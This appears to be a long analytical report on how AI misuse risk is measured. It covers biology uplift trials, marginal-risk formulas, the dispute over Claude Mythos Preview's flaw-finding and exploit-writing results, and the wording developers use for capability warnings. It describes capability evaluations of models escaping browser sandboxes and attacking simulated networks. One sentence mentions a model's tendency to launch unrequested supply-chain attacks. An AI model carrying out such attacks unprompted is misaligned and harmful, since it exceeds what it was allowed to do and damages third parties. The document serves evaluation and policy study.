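But the models also gave bad advice. Participants had to choose the correct fragments and chemicals to assemble DNA, and the models often suggested the wrong ones. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. In the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts. They also found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the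 only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

How much a newer model will help beginners depends on why they fail. If they fail mainly because they lack hands-on lab skills, a model that knows more will help them only a little, but if they fail because the current model picks the wrong DNA fragment, the next model may pick the right one.

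### What an old result says about a new model

Trials with people take so long that the models are often out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and most of the models they tested dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Medical research has the same problem: according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the median randomised trial tested a model that had come out 21 months earlier.

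A null result from an old model is weak evidence about a new one, which may have the ability the old one lacked. People may also have become better at using models since the trial. An old positive result is usually stronger evidence, because a newer model can generally do what its predecessor did. A developer who cites the 2025 trial to show that a 2026 model is harmless therefore has weaker evidence than one who cites an earlier positive trial to justify concern.

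The more recent trials mostly involve trained biologists and written plans. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran one trial on reconstructing a virus and another on planning a biological catastrophe. Anthropic's results include average scores of 0.64 out of 1 for PhD-level biologists with a model and 0.37 for those with only the internet, a relative uplift of about 1.7. *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's tests, reports that people using Mythos Preview on the virus task made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, compared with 6.6 for people using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody in the virus trial produced a complete protocol, and no plan in the catastrophe trial was both much improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

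The comparison with Opus 4.6 is valuable because it shows what Mythos Preview adds to an existing model. However, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical mistakes, one fewer than with Opus 4.6. Either Opus 4.6 was a less useful assistant than its predecessor, or these averages can easily shift by a point for reasons unrelated to the model. If the second explanation is right, some of Mythos Preview's improvement may also be chance.

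Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons but had not reached Anthropic's higher threshold, which concerns new ones. The company called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In one planning exercise, teams of general biologists with Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists.

The outside reviewer MCNAIR points out that the same judgement for the next version, Mythos 5.1, depends mostly on people probing the model and finding its strategic judgement and technical guidance inadequate. Such probing shows the quality of the model's help, but without a comparison group it doesn't measure how much the help adds. No published laboratory trial with novices appears to have used a 2026 model.

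### From uplift to added harm

Uplift is only one part of the danger. *Marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, also depends on how many people try to cause the harm and how bad it is when they succeed:

added harm ≈ attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × damage per success

The formula uses absolute uplift. With invented numbers, here are two models that help different kinds of criminal:

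| | Fraud by many amateurs | Break-ins by a few experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Success rate without the model | 1.0% | 10% |
| Success rate with the model | 1.2% | 60% |
| Relative uplift | 1.2 | 6 |
| Extra successes a year | 2,000 | 5 |
| Damage per success | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| **Added harm a year** | **$2 million** | **$1 million** |

Measured by uplift, the model that helps the amateurs looks almost useless, but it does twice as much harm as the model that helps the experts. A trial would need about 47,000 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the amateurs' rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per cent, but only about a dozen per group to detect the experts' improvement. Trials are best at finding large differences, which are not always the ones that do the most damage. If each break-in costs $1 million, however, the experts' added harm rises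 to $5 million a year, and the model that helps them does more harm.

The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If easier fraud attracts 100,000 more attempts, yearly losses rise from $10 million without the model to $13.2 million with it, so the added harm is $3.2 million instead of $2 million.

For biological weapons, the number of attempts may be the most important unknown. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded an organisation concerned with human survival, says that most people don't want to do terrorism because "They're busy." Those who do want to rarely have the expertise. The article also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who worries that AI could supply the missing skill to a large number of malicious but otherwise average people. In the formula, Manheim's remark is mainly about the number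 of attempts, while Amodei's is about the chance that an attempt succeeds. A laboratory trial with volunteers can measure how much a model improves beginners' chances, but not how many beginners would attempt an attack.

A large uplift in the laboratory need not raise the final risk by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a repeat of Hong and colleagues' trial would go with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This would make sense if, for example, a quarter of the present risk came from people like those in the trial and the rest did not change (0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2). Although the forecast is a judgement rather than a measurement, it shows that a danger claim depends on much more than the size of the uplift.

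### Quantitative risk models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, try to estimate the whole formula in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They have mostly applied their approach to cyberattacks. They choose a scenario, with a type of attacker, target and attack method, and multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that every step of an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They first estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how each would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score.

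The result might be a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90 per cent confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year". A regulator could compare that estimate with a limit, just as aviation authorities require certain failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Aviation has long records of flights and failures, but hardly anyone has recorded how much damage criminals have done because of AI. Murray and colleagues therefore rely on experts' estimates, and are also experimenting with language models as estimators. This reliance on estimates is a weakness because if each of the four quantities could be off by a factor of three, their product could be off by a factor of up to 81. They ask for ranges and run simulations to show how uncertain the result is, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

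The exercise is still useful because people have to say what they disagree about. Two experts who both call a risk "significant" may find that one expects 10 attacks a year and the other 10,000. People can also check the estimates against later events. If the experts predict a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong.

### Forecasting uplift from test scores

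Since companies release models much faster than researchers can run trials, Vaccaro and colleagues propose to forecast uplift from benchmarks. Researchers would collect past trials and find the weights that best link the models' benchmark scores to the uplift people got:

predicted uplift = (weight 1 × score on benchmark 1) + (weight 2 × score on benchmark 2) + …

A developer could put a new model's scores into the formula and save the expensive trials for spot checks and for models with a worrying forecast.

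Any such formula would rest on very little data. A literature search in 2026 found only 11 relevant trials in biology, and these used different people, tasks and comparison groups. A formula with several weights could fit so few results almost perfectly and still predict the next one badly. The newest models also score higher than any in the past trials, so a forecast for them assumes that the old pattern continues. That pattern might change if, for instance, a model becomes reliable enough for beginners to follow without checking.

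The two 2026 studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, used models from the same period and had several models in common, so the benchmark scores were similar. Yet the relative uplift was 5.4 on virology questions and 0.79 on the core laboratory tasks. A formula based only on scores can't produce both numbers. It would need separate weights for each kind of task, and there are even fewer trials of each kind from which to estimate them.

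People have not forecast uplift well either. Experts and experienced forecasters who had not seen the laboratory trial's results predicted completion rates of 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the group with models. They overestimated how many people would finish in both groups and wrongly expected a large benefit from the models.

### What a trial adds to a warning

In its announcement of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic warned of "a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors", meaning advice they couldn't have got elsewhere. An uplift study directly tests whether people can use what the model knows, which a capability test does not. A positive result on a realistic task is good evidence that the model helps people like the participants do something better than they could without it, even if the model is mediocre at everything else.

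A model that helps participants in an uplift study may help them less in its public version, because researchers often remove the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of their participants with models gave no sign of having trouble with safeguards. That is a reason for concern about the models people could already use, though some of those participants may never have asked for anything a safeguard would block.

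A trial with beginners may also leave out the people who would gain most. Experts can judge a model's suggestions and already have the manual skills, so less help might take them further. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can now do some biological design work themselves and let experts test many more designs than before. A trial that only tested whether a beginner could reproduce a known procedure would detect neither effect.

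Other dangers don't involve making anyone better at a harmful task. A patient who stops taking medicine because a chatbot praised the idea has not gained an ability. A trial of people with and without GPT-6 Astra also could not have measured the model's tendency to launch unrequested supply-chain attacks. The participants would not have been trying to carry one out, so there would have been no success rate to compare.

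## The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not release the model generally. Through its Project Glasswing programme, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Marcus called the announcement overblown the next day, and security companies soon published experiments supporting and challenging it. Many of the objections were sound, but they applied to different claims, and people often treated an objection to one claim as refuting the others.

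### What Anthropic claimed and published

Most of the evidence comes from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, and their post makes four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Evidence Anthropic published | What outsiders had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The model found thousands of serious flaws | Accounts of a few repaired flaws, and an expert check of 198 reports | The details of more than 99 per cent of the flaws |
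| It wrote working exploits | Descriptions of several exploits, and 181 successes in a Firefox test | Exploits for flaws that nobody had yet repaired |
| It was far better at this than earlier models | Scores for older Claude models on the same tests | That Anthropic had run its own tests fairly |
| Wide release could do severe harm | An argument from the model's abilities | The forecast itself |

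The flaws were zero-days, meaning the software's makers didn't know about them. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They described a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD, and used it without human help to take full control of a machine.

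Carlini and colleagues withheld most of the details because the software's makers had fully repaired fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. For some of the rest they published hashes, short codes computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash or later swap in a different file with the same hash, so when Anthropic publishes the file, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April. Until then the hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. They promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

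The blog flyingpenguin complained that the model's system card gave no count of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues do claim thousands of serious flaws in their post, but they give only a round number, with no list to support it.

Anthropic's warning was also narrower than some of the coverage suggested. In the system card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, including those from biological weapons and from the model's own misbehaviour. It also said that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic worried mainly that others might misuse the model's hacking skills.

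### Finding flaws

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected that Anthropic had given no false-positive rates or comparisons. False-positive rates matter because a tool that flags every line of a program will find every flaw in it, along with many that don't exist. Her objection applies to the claim about finding flaws, and Anthropic had only a partial answer to it.

Outside experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if this held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic says it sends the most serious flaws to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not a random sample. Agreement about severity is also not quite the same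 as a false-positive rate for everything the model flagged.

Anthropic had a better check for flaws in how a program uses memory. It ran the program with a tool that detects improper memory use and saw whether the reported flaw set off the tool. Carlini and colleagues used this check on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and said they had not yet found a false positive there.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with two older Claude models on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software. The older models each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest severity levels, while Mythos Preview produced 595. This is a real comparison, but it did not include models from other companies.

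AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, published the most widely quoted comparison with other developers' models. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight cheaper models the piece of FreeBSD code containing the flaw Anthropic had showcased, told them what the code was for, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for them. One model explained it fully and another came close, but a third assessed the code as robust.

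After a reader raised the question, Fort also tested whether the models could tell when the FreeBSD flaw had been fixed. He showed six models the flawed code and the corrected code, three times each. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18. They were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to flag the flawed code as the corrected code.

Suppose one of a program's 1,000 functions (self-contained pieces of code) has a serious flaw. At those rates, a search of the whole program would raise about 667 alarms, 666 of them false. One of Fort's six models raised no false alarms, but three runs are too few to establish that it rarely does. A model that wrongly flags 30 per cent of sound code would still have a 34 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in three runs.

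Fort argued that a good system around a model can pick out promising code beforehand and discard false alarms afterwards. He did not claim that cheap models could do the whole job by themselves. Anthropic also used a system of this kind. It had Claude rank each project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, set separate copies of Mythos Preview to work on different files, and asked another copy to check the reports.

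Two other companies tested how much a model's results depend on the code chosen for it. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep gave five models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole file that contained each flaw. Each model had eight attempts per file, and none of the 80 produced a completely correct finding. When Semgrep supplied only the function with the flaw, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time. Opus 4.6 also identified most of the OpenBSD flaw in seven attempts and all of it in the eighth.

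Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* seems to contradict this, because Opus 4.6 found both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three attempts. The results differ largely because Vidoc had the model divide each file into chunks, and then sent a separate copy to examine each chunk. The model's failures when Semgrep gave it whole files were therefore a poor guide to what it could do, much as GPT-4 Turbo's early failures on security tests had been. Under Vidoc's procedure, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw every time but never the OpenBSD one. Neither model fully reproduced Anthropic's findings in two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

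Vidoc still chose files that it knew contained flaws. It reports that scanning a file cost less than $30, but someone who didn't know where the flaws were would have to scan many more files. Anthropic's run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight. Vidoc also doesn't report a count of the false alarms from the other chunks, so Khlaaf's objection applies to this experiment too. Semgrep's *Mythos* makes the same complaint about companies that rush to find a famous flaw after someone else has announced it.

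All these companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells access to its models. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc sell tools or services that would look less necessary if customers could check their code with Mythos Preview. However, AISLE published its full transcripts, Semgrep its test code, and Vidoc some of its prompts, so outsiders can check much of this work without trusting the companies.

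### Firefox and cURL

Results from real software are harder to dismiss as artificial, but they are mixed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Mythos Preview found 271 of them. Epoch AI found a broader increase across 21 notable organisations, where the number of high-severity and critical flaws reported was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

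These figures are good evidence that the flaws were real, because the software's maintainers accepted them. They are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier models. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Opus 4.6 had already found 112 bugs in Firefox, all genuine.

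cURL, a library that programs use to transfer data, gave a very different result. Mythos Preview reported five flaws there. According to Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, its maintainers judged that one was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems to a more advanced degree than earlier tools had.

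People who thought this unfair to Mythos Preview replied that cURL is among the most heavily checked programs and that several AI tools had already searched it, so perhaps there was nothing left to find. That became much less plausible when AISLE found six more vulnerabilities after Stenberg's team had repaired the one Mythos Preview found. AISLE's system had also missed these six before, so its later search may have been deeper, or the system may have improved. Nobody has published a comparison in which both systems searched the same version of cURL with the same budget.

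XBOW, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, compared models directly and found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at identifying possible flaws, especially from source code. When the models had to work from a website's code without trying attacks on the live site, Mythos Preview clearly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But XBOW considered GPT-5.5 the better choice for most purposes because it cost much less. XBOW's test is private, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details with the company.

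Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found many serious flaws is well supported. Its claim that there were thousands is plausible but unsettled while most of them remain secret. AISLE's experiments and the cURL result weaken any suggestion that earlier models could not do this work. The size of the improvement for a given amount of money is also unsettled. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages may be fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws are serious, although its false alarms in cURL show that this varies from program to program.

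### Writing exploits

An attacker who has found a flaw still needs an exploit for it, and here the improvement over earlier models is much clearer.

In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Marcus objected that Anthropic had switched off sandboxing, a defence that confines a web page's code so that a flaw in one part of the browser doesn't expose the whole computer. He concluded that the result was a proof of concept and not an immediate threat.

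The test ran without the sandbox, as Carlini and colleagues disclosed in a footnote, so its 181 successes don't amount to 181 ways to break into a Firefox user's computer. But the missing sandbox doesn't explain the gain over Opus 4.6, which faced the same weakened target and almost always failed. Marcus's point therefore weakens the claim about consequences but leaves the claim about improvement largely intact.

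A later test, ExploitBench, left more of the defences on. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. To earn the highest marks, a model had to escape V8's inner sandbox. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws, with results from two versions of the test combined. The only other model to gain full control was GPT-5.5, for two flaws and with the help of special software.

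Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the tests on its own models. The benchmark's creators then checked the results and transcripts, and an automatic scoring system tested each exploit under several conditions so that a lucky guess would fail. Accepting the result therefore requires much less trust in Anthropic than accepting its claims about secret flaws. Full control of V8 is roughly like taking over one browser tab, though, and an attacker would normally still have to get past the browser's outer sandbox. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview has also written exploits that do this, but in April it had published only hashes for them.

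ExploitGym covers more kinds of software but has fewer defences, since its standard version switches off several protections. It gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6 on 15, a ratio of about 10. Including cases where a model broke in through some other flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36 and lowers the ratio to about 6. Anthropic ran these trials as well, although academic researchers led the project.

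### Attacks on whole networks

AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a longer attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first to do so. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

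The April results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners. AISI later tested a newer version:

| Test | Early version of Mythos Preview | Newer version of Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 32-step company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| AISI's second network, with industrial equipment | None | 3 of 10 | None |
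| Full control of V8 in ExploitBench | – | 21 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

AISI published the newer network results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. The two versions of Mythos Preview help explain why informed people disagreed about whether GPT-5.5 had caught up. GPT-5.5 had caught up with the early version on the first network. Microsoft also used the early version in its test of how well models write rules for detecting attacks, and METR used it to estimate how long a task Mythos Preview could complete.

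The gap on the first network could easily be luck, even against the newer version. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least as large as 6 against 3 would appear more than a third of the time. The gap on ExploitBench is far too large to be luck. GPT-5.5 may therefore be close to Mythos Preview at moving through a weak network and well behind it at writing browser exploits.

AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The lack of defenders and penalties limits what the tests show about consequences, as the missing Firefox sandbox did.

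The evidence supports the claim that Mythos Preview writes exploits far better than Anthropic's earlier models. The claim that it can write them for every major operating system and browser goes beyond the public evidence from April and remains partly unsettled.

### Was it a jump?

Marcus also objected that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than recent models. Such a model can still be dangerous, but Anthropic described "a striking leap", so it is fair to ask whether there was one.

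To measure this, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score of general capability and compared the score's recent rate of increase with its earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which earlier model Anthropic chose as the turning point. Mythos Preview's score was uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it. Most of the benchmarks were internal, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

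The case for a jump is stronger in cybersecurity. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend, mostly for exploit writing, though the same measure puts GPT-5.5 only about three months ahead. AISI also found that both models substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how quickly AI was learning to do longer security tasks, but it did not know whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, so the test had become too easy to show how far ahead the model was.

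Marcus's objection is therefore weak for exploit writing and unsettled for general capability. Exploit writing matters more to the warning because Anthropic withheld the model mainly for its hacking skills.

### If weaker models can do it

His remaining objection was that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did. Some concluded from this that Mythos Preview could not be so dangerous. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, cited AISLE's results and drew the opposite conclusion, that the security problem was "far greater than one company and one model".

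The same fact can't support both conclusions without a further assumption. If cheap models can do something harmless, Mythos Preview is no more dangerous for being able to do it too. If they can do something harmful, Mythos Preview may add little danger, but only because the danger is already widespread, just as a shop adds little danger by selling the same peroxide as the shop next door.

It also matters which part of an attack the cheap models can do. AISLE tested whether they could find flaws and describe how an attack might work, but not whether they could write a working exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit for it:

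| Attacker's help | Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of writing the exploit | Chance of doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 1% | 0.05% |
| A free model that is good only at finding flaws | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| A restricted model that is good at both | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The free model matches the restricted one at finding flaws, but the restricted model adds about 39 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success. Anyone who concludes from AISLE's experiment that Mythos Preview adds little danger is assuming that finding the flaw was the hard part. If a free model could write the exploit just as well, the restricted model would add nothing, but any attacker would have a 40 per cent chance of success.

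Fort reasonably replies that defenders don't need to write exploits, because repairing a flaw stops every attack that depends on it. If cheap models can find most flaws, defenders can repair them without access to Mythos Preview. He says he is not claiming that AISLE's system matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

However, repairs take time to reach users, and publishing a repair can show attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview public information about flaws that developers had already repaired, and it turned some of them into working exploits without further help. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Anyone who had not yet installed the update would have been vulnerable. Finding flaws cheaply therefore helps defenders most when they can also update their software quickly.

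There is some reason to think the danger will spread. Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. AISI sees the same pattern across the industry, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If this is right, other developers will produce models with similar abilities whether or not they intend to. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as strong as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

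### What happened after similar models came out

Anthropic's claim about severe consequences is the hardest to test, because it concerns something the company chose not to do. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit most in the long run, but warned that attackers might gain the advantage in the short term if developers released such models carelessly.

The most direct evidence about users is an anecdote about Anthropic engineers with no formal security training, who asked the model to find a way to break into a program and had a complete working exploit the next morning. This suggests the model can supply expertise the user lacks, but Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried or how often the attempts failed. The engineers also work at an AI company, so they probably know more about software than an ordinary criminal.

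OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 partly tested the forecast. By June 2026, Epoch AI reports, sceptics were pointing out that the model matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and had not led to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. Its strength depends on how likely a visible catastrophe would have been by then if such models were dangerous. If the chance was 30 per cent, the absence of a catastrophe would lower a 50 per cent belief in the danger to about 41 per cent. Someone who had predicted disaster within weeks should lower their belief much more.

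The comparison is also imperfect. GPT-5.5 was far behind on ExploitBench, which measures the skill that worried Anthropic most, and members of the public may face safeguards that testers don't. Victims often can't tell what software an attacker used, so smaller harms could go unrecorded. The incidents Anthropic has described in its own cybersecurity evaluations and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face all came from developers' tests, so they are poor evidence of what criminals have done with a public model.

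In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to release models of this class widely, once it could block their most dangerous outputs, so the release need not be an admission that the April warning was exaggerated. It monitored its Glasswing partners without blocking them, since they needed to study exploits for their work. It planned to block clearly harmful uses, such as making computer worms, and most requests to write exploits in the version for general release.

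The release of Fable 5 is therefore consistent with the warning if the safeguards work. If little harm follows, the underlying skills may never have been very dangerous, or the safeguards may have stopped people from using them. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often people tried to misuse the model and how often they got past the safeguards.

Project Glasswing makes the April forecast even harder to check. Its partners have used Mythos Preview to fix flaws that an attacker with the same model might have found first, so a year without major attacks could mean either that the warning was wrong or that the fixes worked. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that wide release without safeguards would have given attackers a skill that few of them had, but it is unclear whether they would have used it to do severe harm.

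## How much evidence a warning needs

Anthropic could describe working exploits when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. Developers often have much less evidence when they decide what to say about a model, and several say that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. They mean that their tests no longer show that the model is below a threshold, but don't show that it is above it either. Whether that justifies a warning depends partly on the evidence and partly on the consequences of being wrong.

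### What "cannot rule out" means

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The company's policy required them for any model that had reached the relevant weapons threshold or had not yet been shown to be sufficiently far below it. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and called the decision a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). It also wrote that it had been able to rule out this level of risk for every earlier model (announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki). A small uplift trial contributed to the change.

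OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer. It rated the model High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together have pushed the new one over it.

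The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. Seven outside experts thought it could significantly help people who already had some laboratory experience, but found that it still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. It scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a public post that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

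The reasoning is clearest for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company studied past cyberattacks that had caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. The company chose a test for each skill. A model at the High level should pass all three, so a model that fails one is below High. But a model that passes all three may still be below High, because the tests are easier than real attacks. For example, the simulated networks have no defenders.

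The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, so OpenAI could write that it did not reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed every test, but the gap between the two models may have been small. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI links to consistency, the new model scored 90 per cent and the old one 87. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102, which could easily be luck. OpenAI also considered other evidence, but the change from "does not reach High" to "cannot rule out High" need not mean that the model changed much.

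In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September OpenAI made the stronger claim that Astra did meet the Critical level. By then the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks, one of which escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. One of the two ways to qualify as Critical is to find such flaws and develop such attacks against "many" hardened critical systems. The published examples are fewer than that, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI about the rest.

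| Model | What the developer asserted | What it did not assert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Its tests could no longer clearly rule out the ASL-3 threshold | That the model had reached the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains might together have brought the model to High in biology | That the model could help a novice cause severe harm |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | The model passed every test that a High model should pass | That any model that passes is High |
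| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | Early results were too strong to rule out Critical | That the model was at Critical |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | The model met the Critical threshold | That releasing it with safeguards would be unsafe |

On its own, "we cannot rule it out" gives a reader little information, because it is true of any model that nobody has tested. The claim becomes informative when a test that used to be reassuring no longer is. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being at the High level before testing, and every High model passes the tests. If one in five lesser models also passes, then passing raises the probability to 36 per cent. If three in five lesser models pass, it rises to only 16 per cent. To judge how worried to be, a reader needs an estimate of how often lesser models pass.

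These qualifications are easily lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026), although his company had written that it couldn't be certain the model reached that level. Semafor headlined a news item about ChatGPT agent *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025), but wrote in the text only that the model "might" do so. A critic who asks for proof that GPT-5.3-Codex is High can fairly object to Altman's post, but not to the system card.

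Developers have often had weak evidence for their reassurances too. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began to say in 2025 that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, although they had never shown that the previous generation lacked them. In 2026 Anthropic still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below one of its thresholds, but admitted that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A developer without proof either way has to decide which mistake it would rather risk.

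### The cost of a mistake

Philosophers of science have long argued about this choice. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand high confidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

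Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before detonating the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Nobody would have thought it reasonable to detonate the bomb just because no one had proved that it would start one.

One objection is that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has still decided that the evidence is strong enough to accept that probability. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer who says "somewhere between 5 and 30 per cent" takes a much smaller risk of error than one who says "dangerous", and leaves more of the decision to others.

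Douglas (2000) has a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. She takes the term *inductive risk* from Carl Hempel, and it means the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She points out that people act on what scientists tell them, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their errors. Scientists also make choices early in their research that affect which errors are likely, and people who use the results may never hear about those choices.

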